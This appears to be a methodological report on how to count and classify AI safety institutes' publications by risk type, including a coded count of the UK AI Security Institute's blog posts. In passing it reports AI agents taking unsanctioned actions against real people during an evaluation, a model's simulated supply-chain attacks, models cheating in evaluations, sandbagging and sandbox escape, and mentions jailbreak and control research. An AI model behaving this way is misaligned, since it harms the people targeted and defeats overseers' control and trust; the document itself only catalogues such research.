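A search for an institute's work can start with its website, but some of that work appears elsewhere. Staff post papers on arXiv, a server for research not yet peer reviewed, publish others in journals, and keep software in code repositories. A university may also announce a paper that institute staff co-wrote. A thorough search covers all of these sources, with fixed dates and a rule on authorship, such as requiring at least one author to list the institute as an affiliation.

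Delaney and colleagues counted company papers by checking the companies' websites by hand and searching arXiv with a program, but errors in the code left out relevant papers. The first version of the report covered 61 papers in eight research areas, while the corrected version, finished on 25 September 2024, covers 80 papers in nine. The first count was almost a quarter too low and missed one area entirely. The list of neglected areas stayed the same, so the main conclusion did not change. But a summary by Delaney and colleagues on the IAPS website still gives the old total, so people citing the same report may give different numbers of papers.

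An easy way to catch such errors is to list a few publications that the search must find, then check that it does. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) did this when they searched for existing lists of AI risks for *The AI Risk Repository*. They used software that ranks records by likely relevance, so that reviewers can stop before reading every record. Three of their four test papers came up, but a bug had put the fourth several thousand places further down. They switched to a different ranking model and found it within the first two records.

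Comparisons also need to use the same search rule for every organization. In the comments on Stein-Perlman's post, Delaney declined to add DeepMind papers that Conmy had found missing from the company tally, because adding papers for only one company would have been inconsistent. That was reasonable for a comparison between companies, but someone counting a single institute's work should add the missing paper, find out why the search missed it, and rerun the search.

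Applying the same rule to every source would sometimes be unfair. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,775 papers on AI ethics with 1,780 on AI safety. The ethics papers all come from two conferences. AI safety has no equivalent peer-reviewed conference, and researchers often release their newest work informally, so the safety papers include preprints from 35 labs and individual researchers. This gives a fuller picture of each field, but some of the differences between the two sets may reflect the type of publication. Comparing a British research organisation with an American standards body raises the same difficulty. Blog posts are especially awkward to collect. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* presents a database whose compiler was still looking for a better way to include them after releasing it.

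### What counts as one output

On 18 December 2025 the AI Security Institute posted five key findings from its first Frontier AI Trends Report. The post and the report are two documents but one project. Inspect is harder to count because the institute released the software in April 2024, a collection of ready-made evaluations in November 2024 and a toolkit for running AI agents safely in August 2025. These could be three outputs or one long project.

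A workable rule is to count publications that present the same results as one output and count any new work separately. Under this rule, the five findings are counted with the report, and the three Inspect releases are counted separately. Counting only papers would avoid most duplicates but leave out the software and any model evaluation that the institute described only in a post.

The coding scheme also needs a rule for deciding which institute an output belongs to. The British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 in 2024 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 in 2026. Each test should count in both institutes' totals, but only once in a combined total. In August 2024 the UK institute posted a study by the research group Epoch AI, which it had paid to interview researchers about automating AI research. The institute's staff didn't carry out that study, so it is probably better evidence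 about the institute's grants than about its own output.

### Borrowing categories

Researchers can use software to group related papers instead of writing categories themselves. CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* uses a map of research clusters to follow the field's growth. Clusters are good for finding topics nobody thought to look for, but they may not correspond to kinds of harm. For example, a cluster on tricking image classifiers could be relevant to crime, warfare or neither.

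The best-developed set of ready-made categories is Slattery and colleagues' MIT taxonomy, which has 7 domains and 24 subdomains. They collected 1,725 risks from 74 earlier documents and sorted them using an existing taxonomy of language model risks, changing the categories whenever risks didn't fit. The last column below shows roughly where the six risk types fall in the MIT taxonomy.

| MIT domain | Subdomains | Nearest risk type |
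|---|---|---|
| 1. Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation; exposure to toxic content; unequal performance across groups | Bias |
| 2. Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; security weaknesses in AI systems and attacks on them | None |
| 3. Misinformation | False or misleading information; pollution of the information ecosystem | Societal impact |
| 4. Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | Cyber; chemical and biological; criminal misuse; some societal impact |
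| 5. Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency | Societal impact |
| 6. Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Concentration of power; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; competitive pressure; governance failure; environmental harm | Societal impact |
| 7. AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; risks from interacting AI systems | Autonomy |

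The taxonomy is poorly suited to counting the institutes' work. It puts cyberattacks in the same subdomain as chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, which would hide any shift between them, but divides socioeconomic and environmental harm into six subdomains. An evaluation of a model's hacking skills could go under cyberattacks or under dangerous capabilities, which also includes hacking. Slattery and colleagues put each risk in the single most relevant subdomain, but two coders might reasonably disagree about which subdomain fits such an evaluation best.

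The size of the subdomains also affects what researchers conclude. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) used the taxonomy to code the document in which OpenAI sets out which dangerous abilities it will test for. OpenAI prioritized biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and the researchers found that this left 21 of the 24 subdomains without a request for systematic evaluation. Two of those three priorities, cyber and biological-chemical risk, fall in the same subdomain. If the taxonomy had separated them, the same document would have covered more subdomains. It is fair to conclude that OpenAI's list is narrow, but the count of 21 doesn't measure how narrow it is.

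Categories that match the institutes' work make more sense for the main count. The MIT taxonomy is more useful as a second set of codes, for comparison with other research that used it, such as the study of American state committees and the news coverage study described below.

### Three hard cases

RepliBench, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) released in 2025, tests abilities that an AI system would need to copy itself and spread. AISI's research agenda put the benchmark under autonomous systems. One of its 50 tasks at the time required a model to secretly copy out a model's weights while completing a legitimate job. That task could also be described as cyber theft. AISI's topic page *Cyber and Autonomous Systems* lists RepliBench beside simulated cyberattacks.

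One way to choose a risk type is by who would cause the harm. Stealing model weights is a cyber risk if a criminal tells a model to do it, and an autonomy risk if the model does it against its developer's wishes. By this rule, RepliBench belongs under autonomy. So does the institute's September 2026 finding that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations, even though attacking software that others rely on is a cyber technique.

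In a separate taxonomy, Slattery and colleagues classify each risk by whether a human or an AI causes it, whether the outcome is intended, and whether it happens before or after release. They put about a fifth of the risks in neither the human nor the AI group, because the source was unclear or both were involved. A codebook will therefore need a fallback rule, such as coding an output by the harm its researchers emphasise.

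A jailbreak is a technique for getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Researchers might test one with questions about dangerous pathogens, but if it would work just as well for questions about malware, the study is cross-cutting. The UK institute's Boundary Point Jailbreaking, from February 2026, is cross-cutting because it automatically generates "universal" jailbreaks. The institute's October 2026 study of protein models tested whether removing dangerous material from the training data would prevent misuse. Although it tests a safeguard, it belongs under chemical and biological risk because the models are specific to biology.

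A scheme based only on harms has no good place for general jailbreak research. In the MIT taxonomy, it would probably go under attacks on AI systems, in the same domain as leaks of personal data. An institute that did a lot of jailbreak research would then seem preoccupied with "privacy and security". Coding each study by the subject of its test questions would instead inflate the count for biology. It is better to use two columns, one for the risk type and one for the kind of work, such as a capability test, a safeguards test or a tool. Readers can then count all the safeguards work and still see which studies concern a particular harm.

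General software usually has no risk type, but each tool's purpose is worth checking. For example, two of the institute's releases concern sandboxes, the closed environments where testers run AI agents. The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit is cross-cutting because it helps people run many kinds of agent evaluation safely. SandboxEscapeBench measures whether agents can break out, so it counts as autonomy work.

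How cross-cutting work is counted can greatly change each risk type's share. If an institute has 100 outputs, of which 40 are cross-cutting and 30 concern cyber, then cyber accounts for 30 percent of all its outputs but 50 percent of those about a particular risk. Either figure is fine if the reader knows which it is. Dividing the 40 equally among the six risk types is a bad compromise, because general software would then be counted as nearly seven outputs on bias.

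### One label or several

Even with sensible coding rules, some outputs concern several risks. Delaney and colleagues chose the best single category for each paper. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used multi-label coding, allowing up to three. A third option, fractional counting, gives each output one point and divides it equally among the output's categories, much as Strauss and colleagues divided credit among authors.

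These eight outputs from the AI Security Institute show the difference. They were chosen to illustrate the methods, so the results can't be generalized to the institute's work as a whole.

| Output | Single label | All labels |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber evaluation of GPT-5.5 | Cyber | Cyber |
| May 2024 update on model evaluations | Cyber | Cyber; chemical and biological; autonomy |
| Framework for testing misuse in fraud and cybercrime | Criminal misuse | Criminal misuse; cyber |
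| RepliBench | Autonomy | Autonomy; cyber |
| GPT-6 Astra's supply-chain attacks | Autonomy | Autonomy; cyber |
| Data filtering in biological models | Chemical and biological | Chemical and biological |
| Paper on sycophancy | Societal impact | Societal impact |
| Study of chatbots and voters | Societal impact | Societal impact |

The May 2024 update has no obvious main risk, so its single label is the first risk the institute mentions. The fractional score for cyber is 1 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2, or about 2.83 points out of 8.

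| Risk type | Single label | Multi-label, share of outputs | Fractional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 25% | 62.5% | 35.4% |
| Autonomy | 25% | 37.5% | 16.7% |
| Societal impact | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Chemical and biological | 12.5% | 25% | 16.7% |
| Criminal misuse | 12.5% | 12.5% | 6.3% |
| Bias | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With single labels, cyber, autonomy and societal impact tie for first. With multiple labels, cyber is far ahead and autonomy comes second. Fractional counting moves societal impact above autonomy, because each of the two societal outputs counts as a full point for that risk, while each autonomy output's point is split with another risk. It is better to choose the method before counting, so that nobody can pick one afterwards to get the ranking they want.

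Multi-label counting is the right method for measuring how much of an institute's work touches on cyber. Its percentages can add up to more than 100, so they don't show how the institute divided its output. Fractional counting does that better and suits the formula for published share, but splitting each output equally among its risks is a guess. The May 2024 update, for example, may have been mostly about one risk.

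Limiting the number of labels per output can also leave out relevant risks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers at least four of the institute's areas, so a coder with only three labels would have to drop at least one. The safest approach is to record every label that applies and mark the main one, so that anyone can calculate the shares by all three methods.

### Measuring agreement

Even a good codebook leaves room for judgement. To find out how much, two people should code the same outputs independently and compare their answers. The percentage on which they agree is easy to calculate but flattering, because coders who guessed would agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

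**κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)**

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose one coder puts 50 percent of outputs under cyber, 30 percent under autonomy and 20 percent under societal impact, while the other uses 40, 30 and 30 percent. If they assigned labels at random in these proportions, both would choose cyber 0.50 × 0.40 = 20 percent of the time. Adding 9 percent for autonomy and 6 percent for societal impact makes p_e 0.35. If they actually agree on 80 percent of the outputs, kappa is (0.80 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35), or 0.69, which means they achieved 69 percent of the agreement possible beyond chance.

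Correcting for chance agreement matters most for rare categories. Suppose two coders each mark 5 of 100 outputs as being about bias, but only 2 of these are the same. They agree on those 2 and on the 92 that neither marked, so their raw agreement is 94 percent. Chance alone would give 90.5 percent, so kappa is only 0.37. A conclusion about bias from these codes would depend heavily on who did the coding, so coders should report agreement for each risk type as well as overall.

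Cohen's kappa is designed for two coders who have both coded every output. Krippendorff's alpha can also handle more coders, missing answers and ordered scales. It is calculated as 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha also suits multi-label coding, because it can take into account how far apart two answers are. If one coder chooses "autonomy and cyber" and the other chooses "autonomy", ordinary kappa treats the answers as completely different, while alpha can give partial credit. Klaus Krippendorff's *Content Analysis*, a standard textbook, recommends an alpha of at least 0.80 and allows tentative conclusions from 0.667.

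Published studies often don't fully test whether their coding is reliable. When Slattery and colleagues were choosing which articles to include, two of them first screened the same 23 and agreed on 21. But only one person coded each risk, with discussion where needed, and the researchers acknowledge that they haven't tested whether outsiders can use the taxonomy reliably. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh shuffled the order of the papers and the categories and showed the coder only titles and abstracts, but one of them coded the risks in all 3,555 papers alone.

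If agreement is low, the coders should discuss the outputs they coded differently, rewrite the rules and test the new version on different outputs. Testing it on the same outputs would partly measure whether they remembered their discussion.

### Coding by language model

Language models make it practical to code far more text than people could read. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, to sort 36,793 descriptions of harm from news articles into the seven MIT domains. They listed each domain's subdomains in the prompt and told the model to assign exactly one label, using "other" for anything that didn't fit. They gave it no worked examples.

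To check the model's labels, the researchers coded 300 randomly chosen descriptions by hand and compared the two sets of labels using the F1 score. This score, which has a maximum of 1, is high only if the model finds most of the items in a category and is usually right when it assigns that category. The average across the seven domains was 0.90, but the score was only 0.76 for human-computer interaction, the domain that appeared least often in the news.

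The average also covers only the last stage, sorting. Before that, GPT-4o chose which articles reported effects of AI, with an F1 score of 0.82, and wrote the descriptions it later sorted. The researchers found its descriptions satisfactory for 48 of 50 articles. Any harm the model missed in these earlier stages could not appear in the final count, however good the sorting was.

Such checks are still needed with more recent models. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used GPT-6 Luna to rate how far papers on AI ethics and AI safety engage with the other field, and how far they combine the two fields' ideas. They gave it the full text where they could, and used scales from 1 to 4 so that it couldn't default to a middle value. They then rated 272 papers themselves. Agreement between their ratings and the model's was fairly weak, with a kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration.

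Where their scores differed from the model's, the researchers read its reasons and changed their own scores if they found those reasons justified. Kappa rose to 0.68 and 0.62, which they call "substantial" agreement, but the two sets of scores were no longer independent. The changes may well have corrected real mistakes, but they may also have introduced new ones. The kappas from before these changes are a better guide to how the model would do on papers that nobody checked.

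Some failures come from giving the model too little to read. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) gave Gemini-Flash-3 only the titles of companies' publications. Doing the same with the UK institute's posts would be risky, because some topics are clear from the one-line summaries but not from the titles. "Long-Form Tasks" is about evaluating scientific assistants, and a post on a "safety case template for 'inability' arguments" is about showing that a system lacks offensive cyber abilities.

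The same analysis used the model to estimate the probability that each publication was about safety, then rounded each estimate to yes or no. Ten publications with a 40 percent chance each would then count as none, although the best estimate is that four are about safety.

Rare categories are a problem for models as well as people. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 outputs concern bias, and that a model correctly labels 18 of them but also applies the label to 5 percent of the other 980. Those 49 false cases bring its total to 67, more than three times the true number, even though it labels about 95 percent of all outputs correctly. A random check of 300 outputs would include only about six that concern bias, too few to measure the model's performance on them. The checker should therefore read everything the model labels as bias, plus a sample of what it doesn't.

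A single institute's output may be small enough to code by hand. The UK institute's blog, for example, has about a hundred posts, which one person could code in a few days. A language model would then be most useful as a second coder, using the same codebook without seeing the first coder's answers. Disagreements between the two would point to unclear rules or mistakes the first coder made when tired, and a person could settle them.

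### Publishing the codes

Other people can check a count only if they can see the decisions behind it. The published file should list every output with its date, link and labels, including each coder's original answers. It should come with the codebook, the search terms and, if a language model was used, its exact version and prompt. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post also wanted a flowchart, common in systematic reviews, showing how Delaney and colleagues had collected and excluded papers.

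Final labels should also be clearly marked. In the same comments, Conmy complained that the company tally had misclassified two papers as interpretability research, but he had found those labels in a file of GPT-4o's suggestions. Delaney explained that the researchers had reviewed the suggestions and moved one paper to "safety by design" and the other to "enhancing human feedback", but the final labels were in a separate spreadsheet. Putting the model's suggestion and the final label in neighbouring columns would have prevented the confusion and shown how often the researchers overruled the model.

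## A count of the UK institute's posts, 2024 to 2026

On 17 November 2026, the blog page of the UK institute (AISI) listed 97 posts: 23 from 2024, 33 from 2025 and 41 from 2026. The count in this section is new and covers all 97. The coded titles appear below, so readers who disagree with a coding decision can change it and recalculate the totals.

The November copy of the list is missing seven posts that appear in an April 2026 feed of AISI's posts. Three are from 2023, too early for this count. The other four announced a San Francisco office, changes to a research fund, a second fund for alignment research, and Inspect Cyber, a standard for testing AI agents on cyber tasks. Including these four would bring the total to 101, adding one post on cyber risk and three notices. AISI also posted a study of AI monitors on 23 November, six days too late to be included. None of these posts would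 change the order of the risk types in the main table.

### The institute's own labels

Most posts carry a label such as "Red Team" or "Human Influence", and adding these up would be the quickest way to count. The November copy has no label for 27 posts. The April feed supplies 19 of the missing labels, and AISI's pages on *Science of Evaluations* and societal resilience confirm seven of those. The remaining eight of the 27 posts appeared after the feed's newest entry.

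The last column below gives the results of recoding the same posts by risk type, which the next subsection explains.

| Label | Posts | What the posts concern |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | 35 | 20 notices, 12 cross-cutting, 1 autonomy, 1 cyber, 1 criminal misuse |
| Red Team | 13 | 7 cross-cutting, 6 autonomy |
| Science of Evaluations | 8 | 6 cross-cutting, 1 cyber, 1 chemical and biological |
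| Engineering | 6 | 3 cross-cutting, 2 autonomy, 1 cyber |
| Cyber & Autonomous Systems | 5 | 3 cyber, 1 autonomy, 1 notice |
| Human Influence | 5 | 5 societal impact |
| Control | 4 | 4 autonomy |
| Societal Resilience | 4 | 2 societal impact, 2 criminal misuse |
| Safety Cases | 3 | 1 cross-cutting, 1 autonomy, 1 cyber |
| Chem-Bio | 2 | 2 chemical and biological |
| Model Transparency | 2 | 2 autonomy |
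| Analysis | 1 | 1 societal impact |
| Strategic Awareness | 1 | 1 cross-cutting |
| Not found | 8 | 4 cyber, 3 cross-cutting, 1 autonomy |

The labels are a poor substitute for risk types because many are team names, and a team's work can concern several risks. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, for example, credits its results to "our Science of Evaluation team", and the institute also describes setting up a Societal Resilience Team. Of the 11 posts on cyber risk, only three definitely carry the Cyber & Autonomous Systems label. Four others are under Science of Evaluations, Engineering, Safety Cases and Organisation, and the last four are missing their labels.

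The AI Security Institute's blog has no label for criminal misuse, although it is one of the six risk areas in the institute's research agenda. *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* advertises jobs in a "Criminal Misuse" workstream but is labelled Societal Resilience. Cyber and autonomy are separate areas in the agenda but share a label on the blog, so a count by label would not show a shift from one to the other.

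The institute has also relabelled old posts. On an early copy of AISI's research page, whose newest post is from September 2024, nine posts have the label "Research". Five of them are now under Organisation and four have more specific labels. The cross-post of Epoch AI's interviews about automating AI research was first labelled "Research", then "Autonomous Systems" on a later copy of AISI's site, and is now under Cyber & Autonomous Systems. The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit moved from Autonomous Systems to Engineering. Every post on the Red Team page now has the Red Team label, but the page's web address still contains "safeguards", which is probably an earlier name.

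Comparing label counts made in 2024 with counts made today would therefore show large changes unrelated to research. Leaving out Organisation posts as administrative news would also distort a count. In January 2026, AISI's Organisation page included joint tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models, the research agenda, and the May 2024 update with the institute's first published test results. Only 20 of the 35 Organisation posts are administrative notices.

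### Coding the posts by risk type

The codes below are based on each post's title and one-line summary. They follow the rules in the previous section, including the rule about who would cause the harm, with two additions. A notice is news about the institute, such as a partnership, grant, event or progress report, and gets no risk type. A research plan gets the same code as the research it describes.

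Posts on control and human oversight count as autonomy, because they concern AI systems that might act against their developers' wishes. Posts on general safeguards count as cross-cutting. The Epoch AI post counts as a notice, because the institute only funded the interviews.

| Main code | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Total | Share of all 97 posts | Share of the 43 posts with a risk type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
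| Autonomy | 1 | 7 | 10 | 18 | 18.6% | 41.9% |
| Cyber | 2 | 0 | 9 | 11 | 11.3% | 25.6% |
| Societal impact | 1 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 8.2% | 18.6% |
| Chemical and biological | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3.1% | 7.0% |
| Criminal misuse | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3.1% | 7.0% |
| Bias | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Cross-cutting | 8 | 17 | 8 | 33 | 34.0% | – |
| Notices | 10 | 4 | 7 | 21 | 21.6% | – |
| Total | 23 | 33 | 41 | 97 | | |

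These are the posts behind the totals, with shortened titles. An asterisk marks an autonomy post that also concerns hacking.

- **Autonomy:** safety cases at AISI (2024); control measures, RepliBench\*, white box control, ControlArena, misalignment, sandbagging, monitoring of coding agents (2025); SandboxEscapeBench\*, what sandboxed agents can learn, environmental factors, sabotage of safety research, future oversight, cheating in evaluations\*, the Control Red Team, the incident report\*, GPT-6 Astra\*, alignment failures in the incident\* (2026).
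- **Cyber:** the May update, the "inability" safety case (2024); inference scaling, multi-step attacks, cyber defence, Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, the speed of cyber progress, cloud misconfigurations, open-weight models, Kimi K3 (2026).
- **Societal impact:** whether AI should behave like people (2024); societal resilience, chatbots and voters, persuasion (2025); the future of work, how people use AI agents, sycophancy, RealityTest (2026).
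- **Chemical and biological:** Long-Form Tasks (2024); data filtering, rebuilding biological tools (2026).
- **Criminal misuse:** crimes of the future, child sexual abuse material (2025); fraud and cybercrime (2026).
- **Cross-cutting:** the approach to evaluations, Inspect, the interim International Scientific Report, question-and-answer evaluations, early lessons, Inspect Evals, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 (2024); safeguard principles, safety cases for developers, the gap between capabilities and mitigations, the research agenda, HiBayES, safeguard evaluations, LLM judges, elicitation, the joint testing exercise, the Sandboxing Toolkit, open-weight risks, vulnerability disclosure, model security, data poisoning, transcript analysis, the limits of current AI, the Trends Report (2025); Boundary Point Jailbreaking, Inspect Scout, the Engineering Playbook, test-time compute, optstop, the secure testing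 environment, Transect, best practice for developers (2026).
- **Notices:** the other 21 posts.

A single coder made all these decisions, so there is no measure of coder agreement. Some posts could easily have gone in another category. The summary of Long-Form Tasks mentions only "scientific assistants", and the post counts as chemical and biological because the institute treats scientific skill as a misuse risk. Without this post, the blog would have none in that category before October 2026. The post on cheating could count as work on evaluation methods because it is about models that break the rules of the institute's own tests.

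Coding from summaries also hides some risks. The summaries of the o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet evaluations don't mention any risk, so both posts are coded as cross-cutting here, although someone who coded the full reports might give them several risk types. The same is true of the Trends Report.

### Cyber, autonomy and bias

Nine of the 41 posts from 2026 are mainly about cyber risk. Seven of these report evaluations, and two are about defence. One of the defence posts presents work with the National Cyber Security Centre, and the other is the case study on the institute's own research platform. Five of the year's autonomy posts and the fraud framework also concern hacking or cybercrime, so 15 of the 41 posts are at least partly about cyber risk.

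Some of this output depends on how often companies release new models. Three of the seven evaluations each assess one model: Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3. If companies released models twice as often, the institute might publish twice as many such posts without giving cyber risk a higher priority. It could also reuse many of the same tests, so each extra post would take less work.

Two of the autonomy posts resulted from an accident. AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that during a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". The institute had given the models open internet access and disabled some safety filters to find out what they could do. A later post examined why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. The institute presumably did not plan this research, but its two posts suggest that it took the incident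 seriously.

No title or summary mentions bias, discrimination or fairness. If one in ten of the institute's outputs normally concerned bias, the chance of finding none among the 76 posts that aren't notices would be about 0.03 percent. At a rate of one in fifty, it would be about 22 percent. The blog is strong evidence that the institute has not published regularly on bias, but the institute may have published an occasional study, or covered bias briefly in a post whose summary doesn't mention it.

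### How the shares change with the method

The next table shows the shares under different counting methods. The first row repeats the main result. The totals differ between rows because some methods exclude posts or add cross-cutting ones.

| Method | Posts | Autonomy | Cyber | Societal impact | Chemical and biological | Criminal misuse | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main risk type only | 43 | 41.9% | 25.6% | 18.6% | 7.0% | 7.0% | 0% |
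| Without Organisation posts | 40 | 42.5% | 25.0% | 20.0% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 0% |
| Cross-cutting work split equally among six risks | 76 | 30.9% | 21.7% | 17.8% | 11.2% | 11.2% | 7.2% |
| All labels, each counted in full | 45 | 44.4% | 42.2% | 17.8% | 8.9% | 8.9% | 0% |
| All labels, each post divided equally | 45 | 36.3% | 31.9% | 17.8% | 7.4% | 6.7% | 0% |
| Autonomy posts that concern hacking moved to cyber | 43 | 27.9% | 39.5% | 18.6% | 7.0% | 7.0% | 0% |

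Dropping the Organisation posts makes little difference here because only three of them have a risk type. It changes shares of the whole blog much more. Cyber accounts for 11 percent of all 97 posts but 16 percent of the 62 that remain, even though no cyber posts were added.

Splitting the cross-cutting work equally gives bias a 7 percent share, although no post is about bias. Splitting it in proportion to the posts that do have a risk type would avoid this, but would exactly reproduce the first row. It is more useful to ask what the cross-cutting work would have to be about to change the ranking. Seven of the 13 Red Team posts are cross-cutting, and several of these concern safeguards against misuse. Even if all seven were about cyber misuse, which is unlikely, cyber would have 18 posts and would only tie with autonomy.

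A coder could also reasonably treat control as a kind of safeguard, which would move the four posts with the Control label and the one about the Control Red Team into cross-cutting work. Autonomy would then fall from 18 posts to 13, still more than cyber's 11.

Counting every relevant risk type has a larger effect. The six autonomy posts marked with asterisks and the fraud framework each get a second label, and the May 2024 update gets two extra labels. The count also gains two cross-cutting posts whose summaries name particular risks. The joint testing exercise covered fraud and cybersecurity, and the post on capabilities and mitigations covered loss of control. Autonomy then has 20 posts and cyber has 19, so almost all of autonomy's lead comes from giving each post only one main risk.

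The most important result, in the last row of the table, is that autonomy's rank as the institute's leading published concern depends on a single coding rule. The count classifies posts by who would cause the harm. Classifying them by technique instead would move the six autonomy posts about hacking to cyber, which would then lead with 17 posts to autonomy's 12. The rule about who would cause the harm still seems better, because the six posts mostly concern what AI systems might do against people's wishes, but a reasonable coder could choose the other.

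Cyber and autonomy together account for 29 of the 43 posts with a risk type, or 67 percent, under either rule, so the combined figure is much steadier than the separate ones. Societal impact comes third in every row, and chemical and biological risk is never more than one post above joint fourth. The blog's Cyber & Autonomous Systems label doesn't separate the two risks, but it roughly matches the combined category, which this method can count reliably.

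Notices could slightly change the order further down the ranking. Two notices concern grants for "systemic" safety, and another announces a partnership on the security and societal implications of AI voices. If all three counted towards societal impact, that category would have 11 posts, the same as cyber, though notices are weaker evidence than studies.

### Two other lists

The ten papers that UK AISI took to the NeurIPS conference in 2025 provide a partial check on this count, since they include no notices and the institute grouped them by subject. It put four under loss of control and two each under safeguards, the science of evaluation, and real-world resilience. Autonomy is again the leading risk under this grouping.

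The lead is smaller under the blog's coding rules. Two of the four papers under loss of control concern the inner workings of neural networks. One is about a problem with sparse autoencoders, tools that break a network down into features people can understand, and the other draws on the philosophy of science. Research of this kind could help with several risks, so both papers count as cross-cutting. Only RepliBench and a game that measures how well models deceive other players clearly concern autonomy.

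The paper closest to cyber risk introduces SeCodePLT, a benchmark with almost six thousand samples that tests AI coding agents for security weaknesses. It fits the category only loosely, because a coding agent can introduce a weakness by accident, without anyone using AI to attack a computer. The remaining papers are cross-cutting. They include a review of 445 benchmarks, which found that popular ones often fail to measure what they are meant to, and a study of a public competition in which 2,000 participants got AI agents to violate their policies more than 60,000 times.

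The final count for the conference is two papers on autonomy, one on cyber and seven cross-cutting. Autonomy still comes first, but if RepliBench were counted under cyber, the order would reverse, as it does on the blog. Societal impact, third on the blog, has no conference papers, probably because of where researchers publish. The institute's large study of persuasion appeared in *Science* on 4 December 2025, about a week after the institute announced its conference papers.

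A summary's wording can also affect whether a paper is given a risk type. In one of the seven cross-cutting papers, the institute and EleutherAI found that removing harmful data during training could resist malicious fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards. The institute didn't specify in its summary what the harmful data was about, so the paper has no risk type here. The October 2026 post on a similar defence has one because its title mentions biology.

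A June 2026 copy of AISI's list of publications has entries on at least 49 dates going back to October 2024, under 12 labels, none of which is Chem-Bio. The label is also missing from the April feed of blog posts, and both posts that now carry it appeared on 26 October 2026. Counting blog posts instead of papers therefore does not fully explain why the blog has so few chemical and biological posts, though the institute's secrecy about this work could explain both the small number of posts and the label's absence from the publications list.

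The institute's publication list includes an Alignment label, which no blog post has. Much alignment research would count as autonomy, so a full count of the institute's papers might show a clearer lead for autonomy over cyber than the blog count does.

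## Whether the counts moved when governments changed the mandates

Britain and the United States both changed their institutes' mandates in 2025. Britain renamed its institute on 14 February, and the United States renamed its own and gave it a new list of duties on 3 June. If publication counts follow official priorities, the mix of risks covered should differ before and after those dates.

### Britain's change of name

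Ten days after the British institute was renamed, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told Parliament that the new name reflected the priorities its staff "have always focussed on". Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, listed the risks of chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He said the institute's work did not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias, which his department dealt with elsewhere, for example through the Fairness Innovation Challenge competition. He also announced a new team on criminal misuse, which would work with the Home Office.

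Kyle's "always" is wrong if it includes the launch in 2023, when ministers promised to look at everything from bias to loss of control, but it fits the institute's later accounts of its own work much better. The table compares his statement with the tests in UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024), the anniversary review *Our First Year* by the institute's director and chief technology officer (Ilott and Leung), and the AI Security Institute's May 2025 research agenda.

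| Risk type | Tests, May 2024 | Review, November 2024 | Statement, February 2025 | Agenda, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chemical and biological | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as "dual-use science" |
| Autonomy | Yes | Yes | Briefly | Yes |
| Societal impact | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Criminal misuse | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bias | No | No | Not a focus | No |

Bias is missing even from the May 2024 tests, which took place under a government of a different party. It could have been part of the "impacts on society" that Ilott and Leung mention, but they don't say so. Criminal misuse is the only risk type that first appears with the new mandate.

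The 97 posts on UK AISI's *Blog* can be divided at the same date, using the codes from the full count.

| Main code | Before 14 February 2025 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1 | 17 |
| Cyber | 2 | 9 |
| Societal impact | 1 | 7 |
| Chemical and biological | 1 | 2 |
| Criminal misuse | 0 | 3 |
| Bias | 0 | 0 |
| Cross-cutting | 10 | 23 |
| Notices | 10 | 11 |
| Total | 25 | 72 |

Only five of the earlier posts have a risk type, which is far too few to compare shares. The blog's own labels don't allow a comparison either, because 17 of the 25 posts are under Organisation and three have no label. Of the other five, three are under Safety Cases, one is under Human Influence and one is under Red Team.

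Even the jump in autonomy posts could be due to chance. In a random ordering of the 43 posts that have a risk type, the first five would include at most one on autonomy about 29 percent of the time.

The count of posts on bias was already zero before the renaming, so it could not fall. Fifteen of the earlier posts are not notices, and if the institute had written about bias in one post in ten, there would still be about a 21 percent chance that none of those fifteen covered it. The institute may therefore have done a little work on bias in 2024 and then stopped, but there is no sign on the blog of a body of work that ministers could have ended.

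Criminal misuse is the topic the mandate most likely affected. The counts alone don't establish this, because if the three posts on crime were spread at random among the 76 posts that are not notices, all three would fall in the later period about half the time. The order of events is stronger evidence. Kyle announced the team in February, the agenda gave crime its own section in May, and by early July the institute had posted about the crimes of the future. Its next two posts on crime covered child sexual abuse material and fraud, the two crimes Kyle had named.

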